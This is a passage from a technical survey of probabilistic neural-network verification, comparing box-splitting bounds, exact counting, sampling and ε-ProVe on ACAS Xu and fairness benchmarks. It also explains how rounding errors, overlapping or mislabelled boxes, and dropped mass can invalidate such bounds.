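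For example, let two inputs range from 0 to 1, with b = 1.1 − 1.1·x1 − x2 and a target of 0. The program sets x1 to 1 and lets x2 range from 0 to 1, for a total width of 1. This region is a line segment with no area, so its mass is 0 under a continuous distribution. The box with x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from 0.55 to 1 would also meet the target, and it has an area of 0.225, but its total width is only 0.95. For digital images, the program's choice hardly affects the count, because a pixel fixed at one level still contributes a factor of 1.

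For rotations and other geometric changes, PARADE uses a better objective, the sum of the logarithms of the widths. Maximising this sum also maximises the volume, and therefore the probability mass under a uniform distribution. For independent inputs with other distributions, each width would have to be replaced with the probability of its interval.

### When a direct search helps

A direct search can lower the upper bound noticeably if the network has few inputs and its counterexamples are concentrated in a few large regions. The geometric experiments meet the first condition because three or four parameters, such as the angle of rotation and the change in size, describe each altered image. The search looks for a box of these parameters. If they are independent, the box's probability mass is a product of three or four factors.

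PARADE cut each starting box into two pieces and shrank each piece separately, so the resulting regions could not overlap. Plain splitting cut the same boxes into 16 to 40 equal pieces and tried to prove each piece without shrinking it. Over nine combinations of networks and transformations, PARADE succeeded on 356 of 392 problems, and plain splitting succeeded on 33. PARADE took similar or less time for most combinations.

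This is good evidence for shrinking, but it overstates the advantage over a method like ProbabilityBounds, because the competing method divided the box only once, into a fixed grid, while ProbabilityBounds keeps dividing the undecided pieces. Dimitrov and colleagues reported the number of images in each region but not the share of the parameter space it covered, so we can't tell how much these regions would lower an upper bound on p.

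Scattered counterexamples make the upper bound hard to lower, even when the network has few inputs. A box or polytope that contains only counterexamples must lie within a single connected pocket, and Dimitrov and colleagues consider searching every pocket of a neural network generally too computationally demanding. If counterexamples have a total probability of 0.01 and form one pocket, a box that contains half of that probability lowers the upper bound by 0.005. If they form 10,000 equally probable pockets, each search can lower the bound by at most 0.000001.

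When a network has hundreds of inputs, the search can still prove that it fails throughout a neighbourhood of a known counterexample. That proof may matter if an attacker chooses the input, but it is nearly useless for bounding p, as the table above shows.

Splitting does not need a known counterexample, and it tightens both bounds on p, whereas PARADE tightens only the upper one. The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues also uses splitting. It halves any part of the input space that contains both safe inputs and counterexamples, then adds up the parts that contain only counterexamples. This accounts for every pocket of counterexamples, including those that no search has found, but the number of parts can become enormous.

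The verifier can combine the two approaches by searching inside one undecided box at a time. Any region it proves to contain only counterexamples then lies within that box, so it can't overlap a region counted earlier. The verifier subtracts the region's probability mass from the upper bound, cuts the rest of the box into at most 2d pieces and returns them to the list. This makes sense only for a box with a large probability mass in which the verifier has found several counterexamples.

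### Contracting boxes that barely touch the boundary

Li and colleagues noticed that some boxes in their runs overlapped the decision boundary only slightly but still needed many cuts. They suggest contracting such a box until it is entirely safe or contains only counterexamples, but leave testing this for future work.

The worked example shows how shrinking an undecided box could help. Take the box with x1 between 0.48 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 1, which has a mass of 0.26. DeepPoly gives b = 1 − 2·x1, whose largest value on the box is 0.04, so the box is undecided. Moving its left edge from 0.48 to 0.5 leaves a box of mass 0.25 that contains only counterexamples, and the remaining strip of mass 0.01 goes back on the list. Repeatedly halving the original box along x1 instead takes four cuts and eight more analyses to prove a mass of 0.244.

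The contraction does not require analyzing the network again, because b is already known and remains valid on the smaller box. It moves at most one end of each input's interval, so the remainder consists of at most d pieces. The lower linear function can be used in the same way to contract a box that is almost entirely safe, which raises the lower bound.

Contraction proves less than the slicing method of the previous section, which counts every input where b is negative, including those outside the contracted box. But a contracted region is still a box, so its probability mass is easy to compute even when the inputs are Gaussian.

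## How tight the bounds get, and how they compare with exact counting and sampling

Boetius and colleagues tested ProbabilityBounds, the splitting loop described earlier, on a deliberately weak desktop computer with a four-core processor from 2013, 32 gigabytes of memory and no graphics card. One competing tool had no public code and another took too long to rerun, so they compared their running times with published ones from faster machines. The detailed figures below come from their January 2025 preprint. The published paper reports the same overall speed-up, from tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

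### Counting every violation

The best check on a pair of bounds is the true probability, which researchers have computed for three ACAS Xu networks by solving #DNN-Verification, the problem of counting a network's violating inputs. Marzari and colleagues define this problem by a network, a condition that sets the allowed inputs, and a condition on the output that describes a violation. They assume the inputs lie on a finite grid. Dividing the number of violating inputs by the number of allowed ones gives the violation rate, which equals 1 − p when the inputs are uniform.

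#DNN-Verification is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, rather than deciding whether one exists. #DNN-Verification belongs to #P because running the network on an input quickly shows whether that input is a violation. Marzari and colleagues show that it is as hard as any other problem in #P, using a translation from logical formulas to ReLU networks that matches each solution of the formula with exactly one violating input.

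A small example shows how such a translation can work. Let a, b and c each be 0 or 1, and take the formula "(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c)". The first clause fails only when a = b = 0 and c = 1, which is also the only case where ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 instead of 0. The second fails only when ReLU(a − b − c) is 1. Now let

g = ReLU(c − a − b) + ReLU(a − b − c) − 0.5.

This score is negative exactly when both clauses hold. Six of the eight inputs satisfy the formula, so the network has six counterexamples and a violation rate of 75%. Each additional clause needs one more neuron. A fast method for counting a network's counterexamples would therefore also count the solutions of any such formula, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

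This result describes the worst case, and Boetius and colleagues point out that it doesn't determine which problems people can solve in practice. The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues decides which parts of the input space to halve by running a conventional verifier twice on each part, once to look for a violation and once to look for a safe input. They say the method doesn't depend on the grid, but on continuous inputs it would never finish in a case like the worked example, where the boundary is slanted.

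CountingProVe, a randomised method, avoids exact counting over the whole input space, which soon becomes too slow. It repeatedly splits the space at the median of some sampled violations, so that each side should hold about half of the violations, and keeps one side at random. When the remaining part is small enough, the method counts its violations exactly, doubles the count for every split, and reduces the result by a safety factor. The lowest result from several runs is a lower bound on the violation rate, with a stated confidence.

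### Three networks with a known violation rate

ProVe_SLR, a later exact counter, processes many parts of the input space in parallel on a graphics card. The table compares its developers' results on property 2 of ACAS Xu, which concerns a distant and much slower intruder, with the bounds from ProbabilityBounds. Both are for the probability of a violation under uniform inputs.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
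|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4-9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Every exact rate lies within the bounds. Two separate programs produced these numbers, so the agreement also suggests that ProbabilityBounds tested the intended event, despite the error in the printed formula for property 2.

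A rough guarantee takes little time. For network 4-3, ten seconds are enough to prove that p is at least 97%. Tightening the bounds further is slow. Between one minute and one hour, the gap for this network fell from 1.65 to 0.62 percentage points, a factor of 2.7 for 60 times as much computation. The gap for network 5-8 fell by a factor of 2.6. Both factors are close to the 2.8 predicted by the earlier calculation, in which the gap for five inputs should shrink with the fourth root of the computation. If this continued, reducing the gap for network 4-3 to a tenth of its one-hour value would take about 10,000 hours on the same machine.

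Some ACAS Xu problems are much harder. Boetius and colleagues also tried two that they considered challenging, property 7 on network 1-9 and property 8 on network 2-9. After an hour, the bounds on the violation probability were 0% and 30.45% for the first and 0% and 15.23% for the second. In neither case had the loop proved that any box contained only counterexamples.

### Bounds with stated confidence from ε-ProVe

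*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) presents ε-ProVe, which also splits the input space into boxes but judges each box by random samples. It counts a whole box as safe if every sampled input is safe, and as unsafe if every one is a counterexample. It splits the remaining boxes further, down to a minimum side length ε.

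The tolerance limits described earlier determine the number of samples, and they guarantee with a chosen confidence that at least a chosen fraction of a box is safe. In the worked example, counterexamples (x1 + x2 > 1) fill only 0.02% of the box with x1 between 0 and 0.5 and x2 between 0 and 0.51. A sample of 6,905 points has a 26% chance of missing them all, and ε-ProVe would then count the whole box as safe. The resulting error in p is tiny, but the bound is no longer certain.

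Giving up certainty didn't always tighten the bound. Boetius and colleagues compared ProbabilityBounds with ε-ProVe on all 36 networks that property 2 applies to, running ε-ProVe at 99.9% confidence on the same computer. Within a minute, ProbabilityBounds had the tighter upper bound on the violation rate for 16 networks, and for 13 of these it reached that bound before ε-ProVe finished. ε-ProVe had the tighter bound for the other 20. Its clearest successes were on four networks, where it gave an upper bound of 0.00% after one second, while the sound upper bounds from ProbabilityBounds ranged from 0.54% to 1.37% after a minute.

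The full comparison is a better guide than the paper's main comparison, which covers only the three networks in the table above and makes ProbabilityBounds look better. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that these three networks are outliers. The two comparisons also give different figures for ε-ProVe. For network 4-3, the main comparison lists an upper bound of 3.61% after 65 seconds, while the full comparison lists 2.43% after 41 seconds. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

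Even 2.43% is well above the true rate of 1.43%. ε-ProVe still has to cover the safe inputs with boxes, so it also does poorly near slanted boundaries. The boxes are useful for showing where the safe inputs are, but they are an unnecessary limitation if the user wants only the value of p.

### Fairness problems and small perturbations

The comparison with FairSquare is the most direct, because Boetius and colleagues ran both tools on the same computer. The 18 problems involve three tiny networks that use age, education and, in one network, capital gains to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The tools must determine whether the rate of positive predictions for the disadvantaged sex is at least 0.85 times the rate for the other. Half the problems cover only people aged 18 or over.

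The new method solved all 18, while FairSquare solved 14 within the same 15-minute limit. On those 14, the new method took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare took 44. The difference was small for the simplest network with independent inputs, where both tools took 2 or 3 seconds, and largest for the network with three inputs.

All 18 verdicts were "fair", but three changed to "unfair" when the researchers restricted the inputs to realistic values. Both sets of verdicts can be correct, because each applies only to its own input distribution.

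Boetius and colleagues built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from the census data described earlier. The task is to determine whether a ten-neuron network with up to eight input variables treats men and women equally when it predicts income.

| Input variables | Possible inputs | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 41 |
| 3 | 382 | 121 |
| 4 | 38,000 | 219 |
| 5 | 190,000 | 367 |
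| 6 | 1.7 million | 675 |
| 7 | 31 million | 1,314 |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | more than 3,600 |

The method found the first seven networks unfair. As the number of variables rose from four to seven, the number of possible inputs grew about 800-fold, but the method's running time grew only sixfold. Adding the eighth variable, age, multiplied the number of possible inputs by almost 80.

All the inputs are discrete, so one could evaluate the network on each of them. The researchers found that this enumeration was faster for up to three variables and slower after that, but their program may have been slower than necessary. Evaluating a ten-neuron network on 31 million inputs takes roughly 20 billion multiplications. Even an old processor should finish these in well under a minute, although the program must also compute each input's probability. A well-optimised enumeration might therefore have been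 faster on all seven problems.

SpaceScanner, a tool from 2020, runs a network on a concrete input, records which neurons are active, and derives the polytope of inputs that activate the same neurons. Its developers used it to measure how often ACAS Xu network 1-1 changes its advice when two of its five inputs vary by up to 5% of their range. Boetius and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 starting points and five possible outputs, for the 125 probabilities mentioned earlier. ProbabilityBounds took an average of 21 seconds to reach the target gap of 0.1 percentage points, with a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209.

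SpaceScanner's published average was 33 minutes, about 94 times as long, on a server processor with up to 46 threads. SpaceScanner had the hardware advantage, but the problems were not identical, because the original training data isn't public and Boetius and colleagues picked their own starting points at random. The two studies' conclusions about the network also differed. In the newer one, "clear of conflict" was the most likely advice around all 25 points, with a probability of at least 62%, whatever the advice at the point itself. The researchers caution that 25 points are too few to describe the network as a whole.

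### Why not just sample?

Anyone who wants only the value of p can draw random inputs, run the network on each and count the violations. For network 4-3, whose violation rate is 1.43%, the standard error with a million samples is

√(0.0143 × 0.9857 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.012 percentage points.

With a million samples, a 99.9% confidence interval extends 3.29 standard errors in each direction, or about ±0.04 percentage points. The sound bounds were still about 0.63 points apart after an hour, and about 15,400 samples would be enough to get an interval that wide. An ACAS Xu network has roughly 13,000 weights, so a million evaluations take about 13 billion multiplications, which takes seconds.

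Requiring more confidence doesn't widen the interval much. With a one-in-a-billion chance of error, the interval from a million samples is still narrower than ±0.1 points. The interval also doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm et al., 2025) proves a similar result for a statistical form of robustness, where the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the input dimension, and applies its method to networks too large for formal verification.

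The #P-hardness of exact counting does not rule out fast sampling, because sampling is random and aims only for an error of some number of percentage points. The hardness result does rule out fast exact answers and, under standard assumptions, fast deterministic methods that always get within a constant factor of the number of safe inputs. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* cites it as the reason for settling for statistical guarantees. Its method, RF-ProVe, uses randomised decision trees to propose regions where the specification holds.

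The number of inputs largely determines which approach gives the narrower interval for the same effort. The error of sampling falls with the square root of the number of samples, so an interval a tenth as wide takes 100 times as many. For splitting with whole boxes, the earlier calculation gives these figures:

| Method | Extra work for an interval a tenth as wide |
|---|---|
| Splitting, 2 inputs | 10 times |
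| Splitting, 3 inputs | 100 times |
| Splitting, 5 inputs | 10,000 times |
| Splitting, 8 inputs | 10 million times |
| Sampling, any number of inputs | 100 times |

Splitting improves faster than sampling with two inputs, at the same rate with three, and more slowly with four or more. Splitting should improve faster if it also counts the part of each box that linear bounds prove safe. By the rough calculation in the section on that method, it would then match sampling's rate at six inputs instead of three, if computing the masses of the sliced boxes didn't take too long. With hundreds of inputs, sampling is clearly better, and even Wang and Tsiotras, whose BaB-prob splits neurons to handle such networks, estimate their probabilities from samples.

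### What sound bounds offer in return

The advantage of a sound bound is certainty, and there is little reason to give that up when the bounds tighten quickly. In the SpaceScanner experiment, where only two inputs varied, the bounds took an average of 21 seconds to come within 0.1 percentage points of each other. When the probability is near 90%, sampling would need about 4 million inputs to match this at 99.9% confidence. That also takes seconds, so certainty added little time. A sound bound can also settle the question quickly when p is far from the required threshold, as in the ten-second proof that p is at least 97% for network 4-3.

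Certainty also helps when someone has a reason to mislead others. A developer could repeat a sampling test until a lucky run gave the desired answer, but a sound bound holds whatever random numbers are used. However, an auditor can prevent such repeated attempts by fixing the random seed or drawing the samples themselves.

For very rare violations, sound bounds tell us more than sampling when a verifier can prove all or nearly all of the input region safe. Sampling can't distinguish a violation probability of zero from one of a billionth. If none of a million samples is a violation, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the probability is below 0.0007%, and proving a smaller figure requires proportionally more samples. Sound bounds are more informative only if the gap between them is smaller than 0.0007%, but for the four networks on which ε-ProVe reported 0.00%, the sound upper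 bounds after a minute were about a thousand times higher than 0.0007%.

Splitting can also show the regions where the network is safe, while sampling returns only isolated points. Marzari and colleagues suggest using the locations of violations to block unsafe actions while the network runs, or to retrain it.

After an hour, the safe boxes for network 4-3 contained 98.25% of the inputs. A monitor could let the network act only on inputs in those boxes and hand all others to a backup system. Even an exact value of p would not make this possible, because it doesn't identify which inputs are safe. The monitor would intervene on 1.75% of inputs and would never let a violation through. The network violates the specification on 1.43% of inputs, so the monitor would intervene unnecessarily on only 0.32% of inputs.

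This argument holds for any input distribution, but it requires storing the boxes and searching them quickly. ProbabilityBounds keeps only the two running totals, so the user would have to modify it to save each safe box. If occasional errors are acceptable, the boxes from ε-ProVe could serve the same purpose.

**Reuse under another distribution.** The proofs about boxes remain valid under a new input distribution, as the Gaussian version of the worked example showed. The old boxes may fit the new distribution badly, but if the new density is nowhere more than k times the old one, the undecided mass grows by at most a factor of k. For network 4-3, a density at most five times the uniform one would give a gap of at most 3.15 points.

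This is a weak reason to prefer splitting for one new distribution, because a fresh sample takes seconds. It is a stronger reason when there are many distributions, or when someone else will choose the distribution later. Boetius and colleagues mention that a fairness auditor might deliberately choose a distribution unfavourable to the network. With a stored set of boxes, the auditor could search for the worst case without running the network again.

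### When the distribution itself is uncertain

The probability boxes mentioned earlier cover a whole set of distributions at once. Suppose the inputs in the Gaussian version of the worked example still have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the mean of x1 could be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The probability that x1 exceeds 0.5 is then between 0.115 and 0.212. Every input with x1 above 0.5 is a counterexample, but we can subtract only the smaller probability from 1, so the upper bound on p rises from 0.841 to 0.885.

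When there are many regions, taking the least favourable mass for each separately makes the result looser than necessary, because there may be no single distribution that is worst for all of them. Chwiałkowski and colleagues propose a sampling-based way of propagating probability boxes through the network as an alternative to the conservative guaranteed method. Probability boxes suit applications where engineers know the limits of a sensor's error but not its exact distribution.

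### Sampling inside the linear bounds

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* uses samples at an earlier stage. Its method, PT-LiRPA, uses the sampled neuron ranges described above to compute the linear bounds of CROWN and related methods. A narrower range gives a tighter upper line for each unstable neuron, and therefore tighter bounds on g.

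The left half of the worked example shows the risk. The first neuron's input ranges from −2 to 1. If the sampled values run only from −1.97 to 0.97, the upper line based on them equals 0.98 at an input of 1, where the neuron's true output is 1, so the line is no longer an upper bound in that corner. PT-LiRPA would gain nothing from sampled ranges in the first layer, because DeepPoly's ranges are already exact there. They help in deeper layers, where the guaranteed ranges can be much wider than the true ones.

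Conventional robustness questions ask how far an input can change before the classification might change. With at least 99% confidence, PT-LiRPA certified changes up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods, and up to 3.31 times as large as those from earlier probabilistic methods such as PROVEN. It also answered some competition problems that the leading formal verifiers had left unresolved, and the researchers present it as a complement to formal verification for such cases. The tolerance limits alone control only how often an input falls outside the estimated range, so the researchers also bound how far a sampled minimum is likely to be from the true one.

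## Checking that a computed bound is valid and useful

To check bounds such as 0.625 ≤ p ≤ 0.719, we need the trained network, the written requirement behind the score g, the input distribution, and a list of all the boxes with their labels. With just the two numbers, we can catch only obvious errors, such as a lower bound that exceeds the upper one.

### Rounding errors in the bounds on g

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes rounding in the verifier's calculations from rounding when the network itself runs.

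A verifier that doesn't account for rounding error may compute L = 0.0000001 for a box where the correct value is slightly negative, and then record the box as safe. Rounding error in U can likewise make the upper bound on p too low. DeepPoly avoids this by rounding outward. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume exact arithmetic in both places. α,β-CROWN relies on the auto_LiRPA library, which Boetius and colleagues also used.

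Even a correct bound for a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, whose results can depend on the order of additions. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 evaluated from left to right gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested well-known verifiers on networks altered to misbehave under a particular precision or order of additions. Every verifier, including DeepPoly and several based on CROWN, missed the misbehaviour in at least two of the four kinds of test.

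Researchers have also refuted individual proofs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found counterexamples for 82 of 320 combinations of an image and a software implementation that the verifier MIPVerify had claimed were robust. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition a second time, accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001. This reduced the combined number of credited proofs in the main track for four tools, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT, from 4,129 to 4,078.

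Ordinary networks seem to be at less risk. Murray tested a certifier that computes exactly and has a machine-checked proof of its correctness. At the usual perturbation sizes, a search found no false certificates for three ordinarily trained image classifiers. After Murray altered their weights to magnify rounding errors, the same search found 24, 204 and 370 false certificates.

The effect on p is usually small. If the deployed network's score differs from g by at most δ, whether an input x meets the specification can change only if |g(x)| ≤ δ. In the worked example with uniform inputs, the probability of drawing such an input is about 0.75·δ, which is less than one in a million for δ = 0.000001.

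If the exact and deployed outputs differ by at most δ, a verifier can guarantee that its bounds hold for the deployed network by counting a box as safe only if L ≥ δ, and as a counterexample box only if U < −δ. The gap between the probability bounds then can't fall below the probability mass of inputs with |g(x)| < δ. Murray derives such a δ for all inputs within a given distance of a chosen one. Szász and colleagues recommend that the verifier use the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions as the deployed network. Jia and Rinard also suggest networks restricted to coarse, evenly spaced values, for which rounding can remove the numerical error.

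Precision makes a large difference to the cost of sound rounding. Murray ran GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, on five image classifiers. In double precision, sound rounding lost no certificates. In single precision, GPUPoly certified at most 0.02% of test images on four of the networks, compared with 41% to 74% in double precision. (These figures count only correctly classified images.)

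The total mass of the boxes that only just passed, with L between 0 and δ or U between −δ and 0, shows how much depends on rounding. In the worked example, the two left-hand quadrants have L = 0 exactly, so the boxes containing half of all inputs would need further splitting.

### Rounding errors in the summed mass

Boetius and colleagues' method does not account for this kind of rounding, which can make either bound invalid. The error grows with the number of boxes.

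Deep-learning software often stores numbers in single precision, where neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10^−8 apart. Suppose the lower bound ℓ has reached 0.5 and the loop adds ten million safe boxes, each with a mass of 4 × 10^−8. The correct total is 0.9, but rounding to the nearest available number makes each addition raise ℓ by 6 × 10^−8 instead of 4 × 10^−8, so ℓ reaches 1 after about 8.4 million boxes. If the masses are below 3 × 10^−8, each addition rounds back to the old total and ℓ stops increasing.

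In double precision, 100 million additions produce a total error of at most about 6 × 10^−9. Lowering ℓ and raising u by 10^−8 covers this error, but masses computed with a function such as erf need their own allowance. Repeated halving under a uniform distribution avoids the problem almost entirely, because every mass is a power of 2 and the computer stores it exactly. Readers can check a reported bound by adding up the masses again in higher precision or as exact fractions.

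### Regions counted twice

Overlapping regions make the lower bound too high or the upper bound too low. Overlaps can come from separate searches, from a restarted program that adds its last batch again, or from a split that puts the same integer on both sides.

A first check is to add up the safe, counterexample and undecided masses. The undecided mass has to come from the list of undecided boxes, because calculating it as u − ℓ makes the total 1 automatically. A total above 1 proves that the program counted something twice. A total below 1 means some pieces are missing, which doesn't invalidate the bounds as long as u is 1 minus the counterexample mass. A total of 1 doesn't rule out double counting, because a missing piece can offset a duplicate.

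Comparing boxes directly is more reliable. Two boxes don't overlap if, in at least one dimension, one ends at or before the start of the other.

A proof about the splitting code can rule out overlaps in advance. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave such a proof for VERAPAK, a verifier that repeatedly splits boxes. They modelled its splitting procedure in Dafny, a programming language with automatic proof checking. The procedure cuts M of a box's dimensions into d equal parts each, giving d^M pieces. Dafny confirmed that every piece lies inside the original box, that no two pieces overlap, and that their volumes add up to the original volume. About 100 of the model's roughly 400 lines describe the algorithm, and the rest guide the proof. Checking it took just over two minutes.

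The splitting loop also provably ends, because floating-point numbers have a smallest spacing and no interval can be split forever. This proof doesn't usefully limit the running time, since it allows up to 750 successive halvings for five inputs that each range from −1 to 1.

The proof has two other limitations:

- It assumes that the tool classifying each box is correct.
- It uses exact real numbers, whereas VERAPAK's Python code uses floating-point numbers. The researchers therefore tested the code on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violations, but their comparisons allowed relative errors of 0.01%, so small overlaps could have gone unnoticed.

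The algorithm uses different formulas to compute the upper end of one piece and the lower end of the next. In double precision, when the interval from 0 to 1 is cut into ten parts, one piece ends at 0.6 and the next starts at 0.6000000000000001, which leaves a small gap. With other numbers, the pieces can overlap. Storing each cut point once and using it for both pieces avoids these errors.

### Boxes with the wrong label

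VERAPAK calls a region unsafe if it contains at least one counterexample. This definition is sensible for finding failures, but subtracting the mass of such regions from 1 makes the upper bound on p too low.

In round 2 of the worked example, the two left-hand quadrants are safe and each right-hand quadrant contains a counterexample. If we recorded both right-hand quadrants as counterexample regions, the upper bound would fall to 0.5. The lower bound is also 0.5, so the result would look exact, although p is 0.6875.

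Sampling quickly detects this error. In the right half, 37.5% of inputs satisfy the specification, so ten random points from that half have a more than 99% chance of including at least one that satisfies it.

A program can also reverse every label by misreading the verdicts. In the competition's format, the specification describes a violation, so "satisfiable" means that a counterexample exists and "unsatisfiable" means that the box is safe. A program that confuses the two returns bounds on 1 − p instead of p.

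### Sampled quantities in a supposedly certain bound

Either the lower or the upper bound can be uncertain if it relies on estimates of neuron ranges, polytope volumes or box masses. Even tools in formal verification competitions may use such estimates. For example, NNV's developers added a method to their tool for the 2025 competition that is based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique, and stated that it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

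Confidence levels for individual boxes don't carry over to the whole bound. If each of 10,000 boxes is correct with 99.9% confidence and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are correct can be as low as 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

If recomputing L, U and the masses on the same boxes with a different random seed changes any of them, the bound depends on random samples.

### Errors in the verifier's code

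Code that implements a correct method can still have bugs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 counterexamples that standard attacks fail to find, then checked whether verifiers wrongly proved those cases safe.

The benchmark exposed an error in auto_LiRPA. For average-pooling layers, which replace small patches of an image with their averages, the library computed bounds as if the patches never overlapped. When they did, it returned invalid bounds without a warning. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used the library and returned false results for two of the networks. The developers have since fixed the error. The error could not have affected Boetius and colleagues' experiments, which used fully connected networks without pooling layers.

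Agreement between two verifiers that share a library is therefore weak evidence. The 2023 version of another verifier, Marabou, also wrongly proved properties of three networks. Its developers suspected the connection to an external solver, but the cause remains unknown.

Code errors can make either bound invalid, so it helps to test the program on problems with known answers. The competition includes networks built from logical formulas whose correct verdicts are known. The worked example can test bounds on p, because any interval that excludes the true value, 0.6875, reveals a fault.

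### Cut-off tails and dropped boxes

The bounds remain valid when part of the input space is ignored, as long as its probability mass stays in the gap between them. In the Gaussian version of the worked example, the square from −1 to 1 has a mass of 0.911. Inside it, the left half and the safe box next to it have a total mass of 0.689, and the counterexample strip has a mass of 0.130.

The correct bounds are 0.689 and 1 − 0.130 = 0.870. A program that left out the other 8.9% of inputs would subtract 0.130 from 0.911 and report an upper bound of 0.781, which is too low because p is about 0.788.

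Some programs rescale the distribution so that the region they keep has a total mass of 1. If that region has mass m under the original distribution, and ℓ′ and u′ are the rescaled bounds, then

m·ℓ′ ≤ p ≤ m·u′ + (1 − m).

Truncating the input distribution loses more probability mass as the number of inputs grows. If the inputs are independent Gaussians and each is cut off at three standard deviations from its mean, the loss is 0.27% for one input, 1.3% for five and 88% for 784.

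Dropped boxes need the same treatment. In the worked example with uniform inputs, six undecided squares remain after round 4, each with a mass of 1/64. Suppose the program drops all six because they are too small.

| Treatment of the dropped squares | Reported bounds on p | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their mass in the gap | 0.625 to 0.719 | yes |
| Count them as safe | 0.719 to 0.719 | no, the lower bound is too high |
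| Count them as counterexamples | 0.625 to 0.625 | no, the upper bound is too low |
| Ignore them and rescale the rest | 0.690 to 0.690 | no, the lower bound is too high |

The rescaled figure is close to the true value of 0.6875, so a sampling test might not reveal the error. The reliable check is to confirm that the gap between the upper and lower bounds equals 1 minus the total decided mass.

### True bounds that don't help

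The bounds hold only for the assumed input distribution. For example, Boetius and colleagues assume uniform inputs for ACAS Xu, but real aircraft encounters are unlikely to be uniformly distributed.

Recording real inputs and counting how many fall in each group of boxes can reveal a mismatch between the assumed and real input distributions. If the safe boxes have an assumed probability of 0.625 but contain only 40% of a large sample of recorded inputs, the assumed distribution is wrong. If no event's real probability differs from its assumed probability by more than τ, the real p lies between ℓ − τ and u + τ. With τ = 0.05, the bounds 0.625 and 0.719 become 0.575 and 0.769.

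In a network without biases, such as the three ordinary classifiers in Murray's tests, every output is 0 wherever all units in the last hidden layer are inactive, so all labels tie. If such a region has positive probability, the lower bound can stop improving, and a tiny rounding error may determine whether the deployed network meets the specification there.

The user can diagnose this by counting how many random inputs have a score within 0.000001 of 0. If there are many, the next step is to bound the probabilities of g ≥ ε and g ≥ −ε separately, as described earlier. If they differ greatly, the user first has to decide what should happen in a tie.

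The gap between the bounds normally shrinks slowly when a network has more than a few inputs. If it shrinks more slowly than the earlier calculation predicts, the next step is to sample points from the undecided boxes with the most probability mass.

| What the undecided boxes show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Safe inputs and counterexamples, in small boxes | a complicated decision boundary | count the parts that linear bounds decide |
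| One side as long as at the start | the cutting rule ignores that input | cut the longest edge at regular intervals |
| Only one kind of input, with g well away from 0 | loose bounds on g | α-CROWN or smaller boxes |
| Many inputs with g almost exactly 0 | ties | the two conditions with ε |
| Much less total mass than the gap | dropped boxes or cut-off tails | a lower threshold or a larger region |

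### A cheap test and a checklist

One way to check a computed bound is to draw 10,000 inputs from the assumed distribution and run the deployed network on each. The results should be judged by the written requirement instead of the formula for g, so that the test can also expose an error in the formula.

First, the share of sampled inputs that meet the requirement should fall inside the interval, allowing for sampling error. In the worked example, the standard error is about 0.005, so an estimate 0.02 outside the interval would be strong evidence of a fault. Second, every sampled input in a decided box should match the box's label. A single mismatch proves that something is wrong, although the cause may be rounding if the score is very close to 0. Third, the share of sampled inputs in each group of boxes should match the group's reported mass. In the earlier example, the two overlapping counterexample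 boxes had a reported mass of 0.36, but only about 24% of inputs would fall in them.

If wrongly labelled boxes contain counterexamples or safe inputs with a total probability mass of 0.03%, the second comparison has a 95% chance of finding at least one. It can miss rarer errors, as the hidden counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues show, so passing this comparison doesn't prove that a bound is sound.

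Before relying on an interval:

1. Check that the score expresses the requirement and that the input distribution resembles real use.
2. Find out whether the bounds on g allow for rounding, both in the verifier and in the deployed network.
3. Recompute the masses in higher precision, and check that no boxes overlap.
4. Confirm that every counterexample box has a proof that g is negative throughout.
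5. Make sure that no sampled quantity affects L, U or a mass.
6. Check that the gap includes all cut-off tails and dropped boxes.
7. Run the verifier on a problem with a known answer.
8. Run the sampling test.
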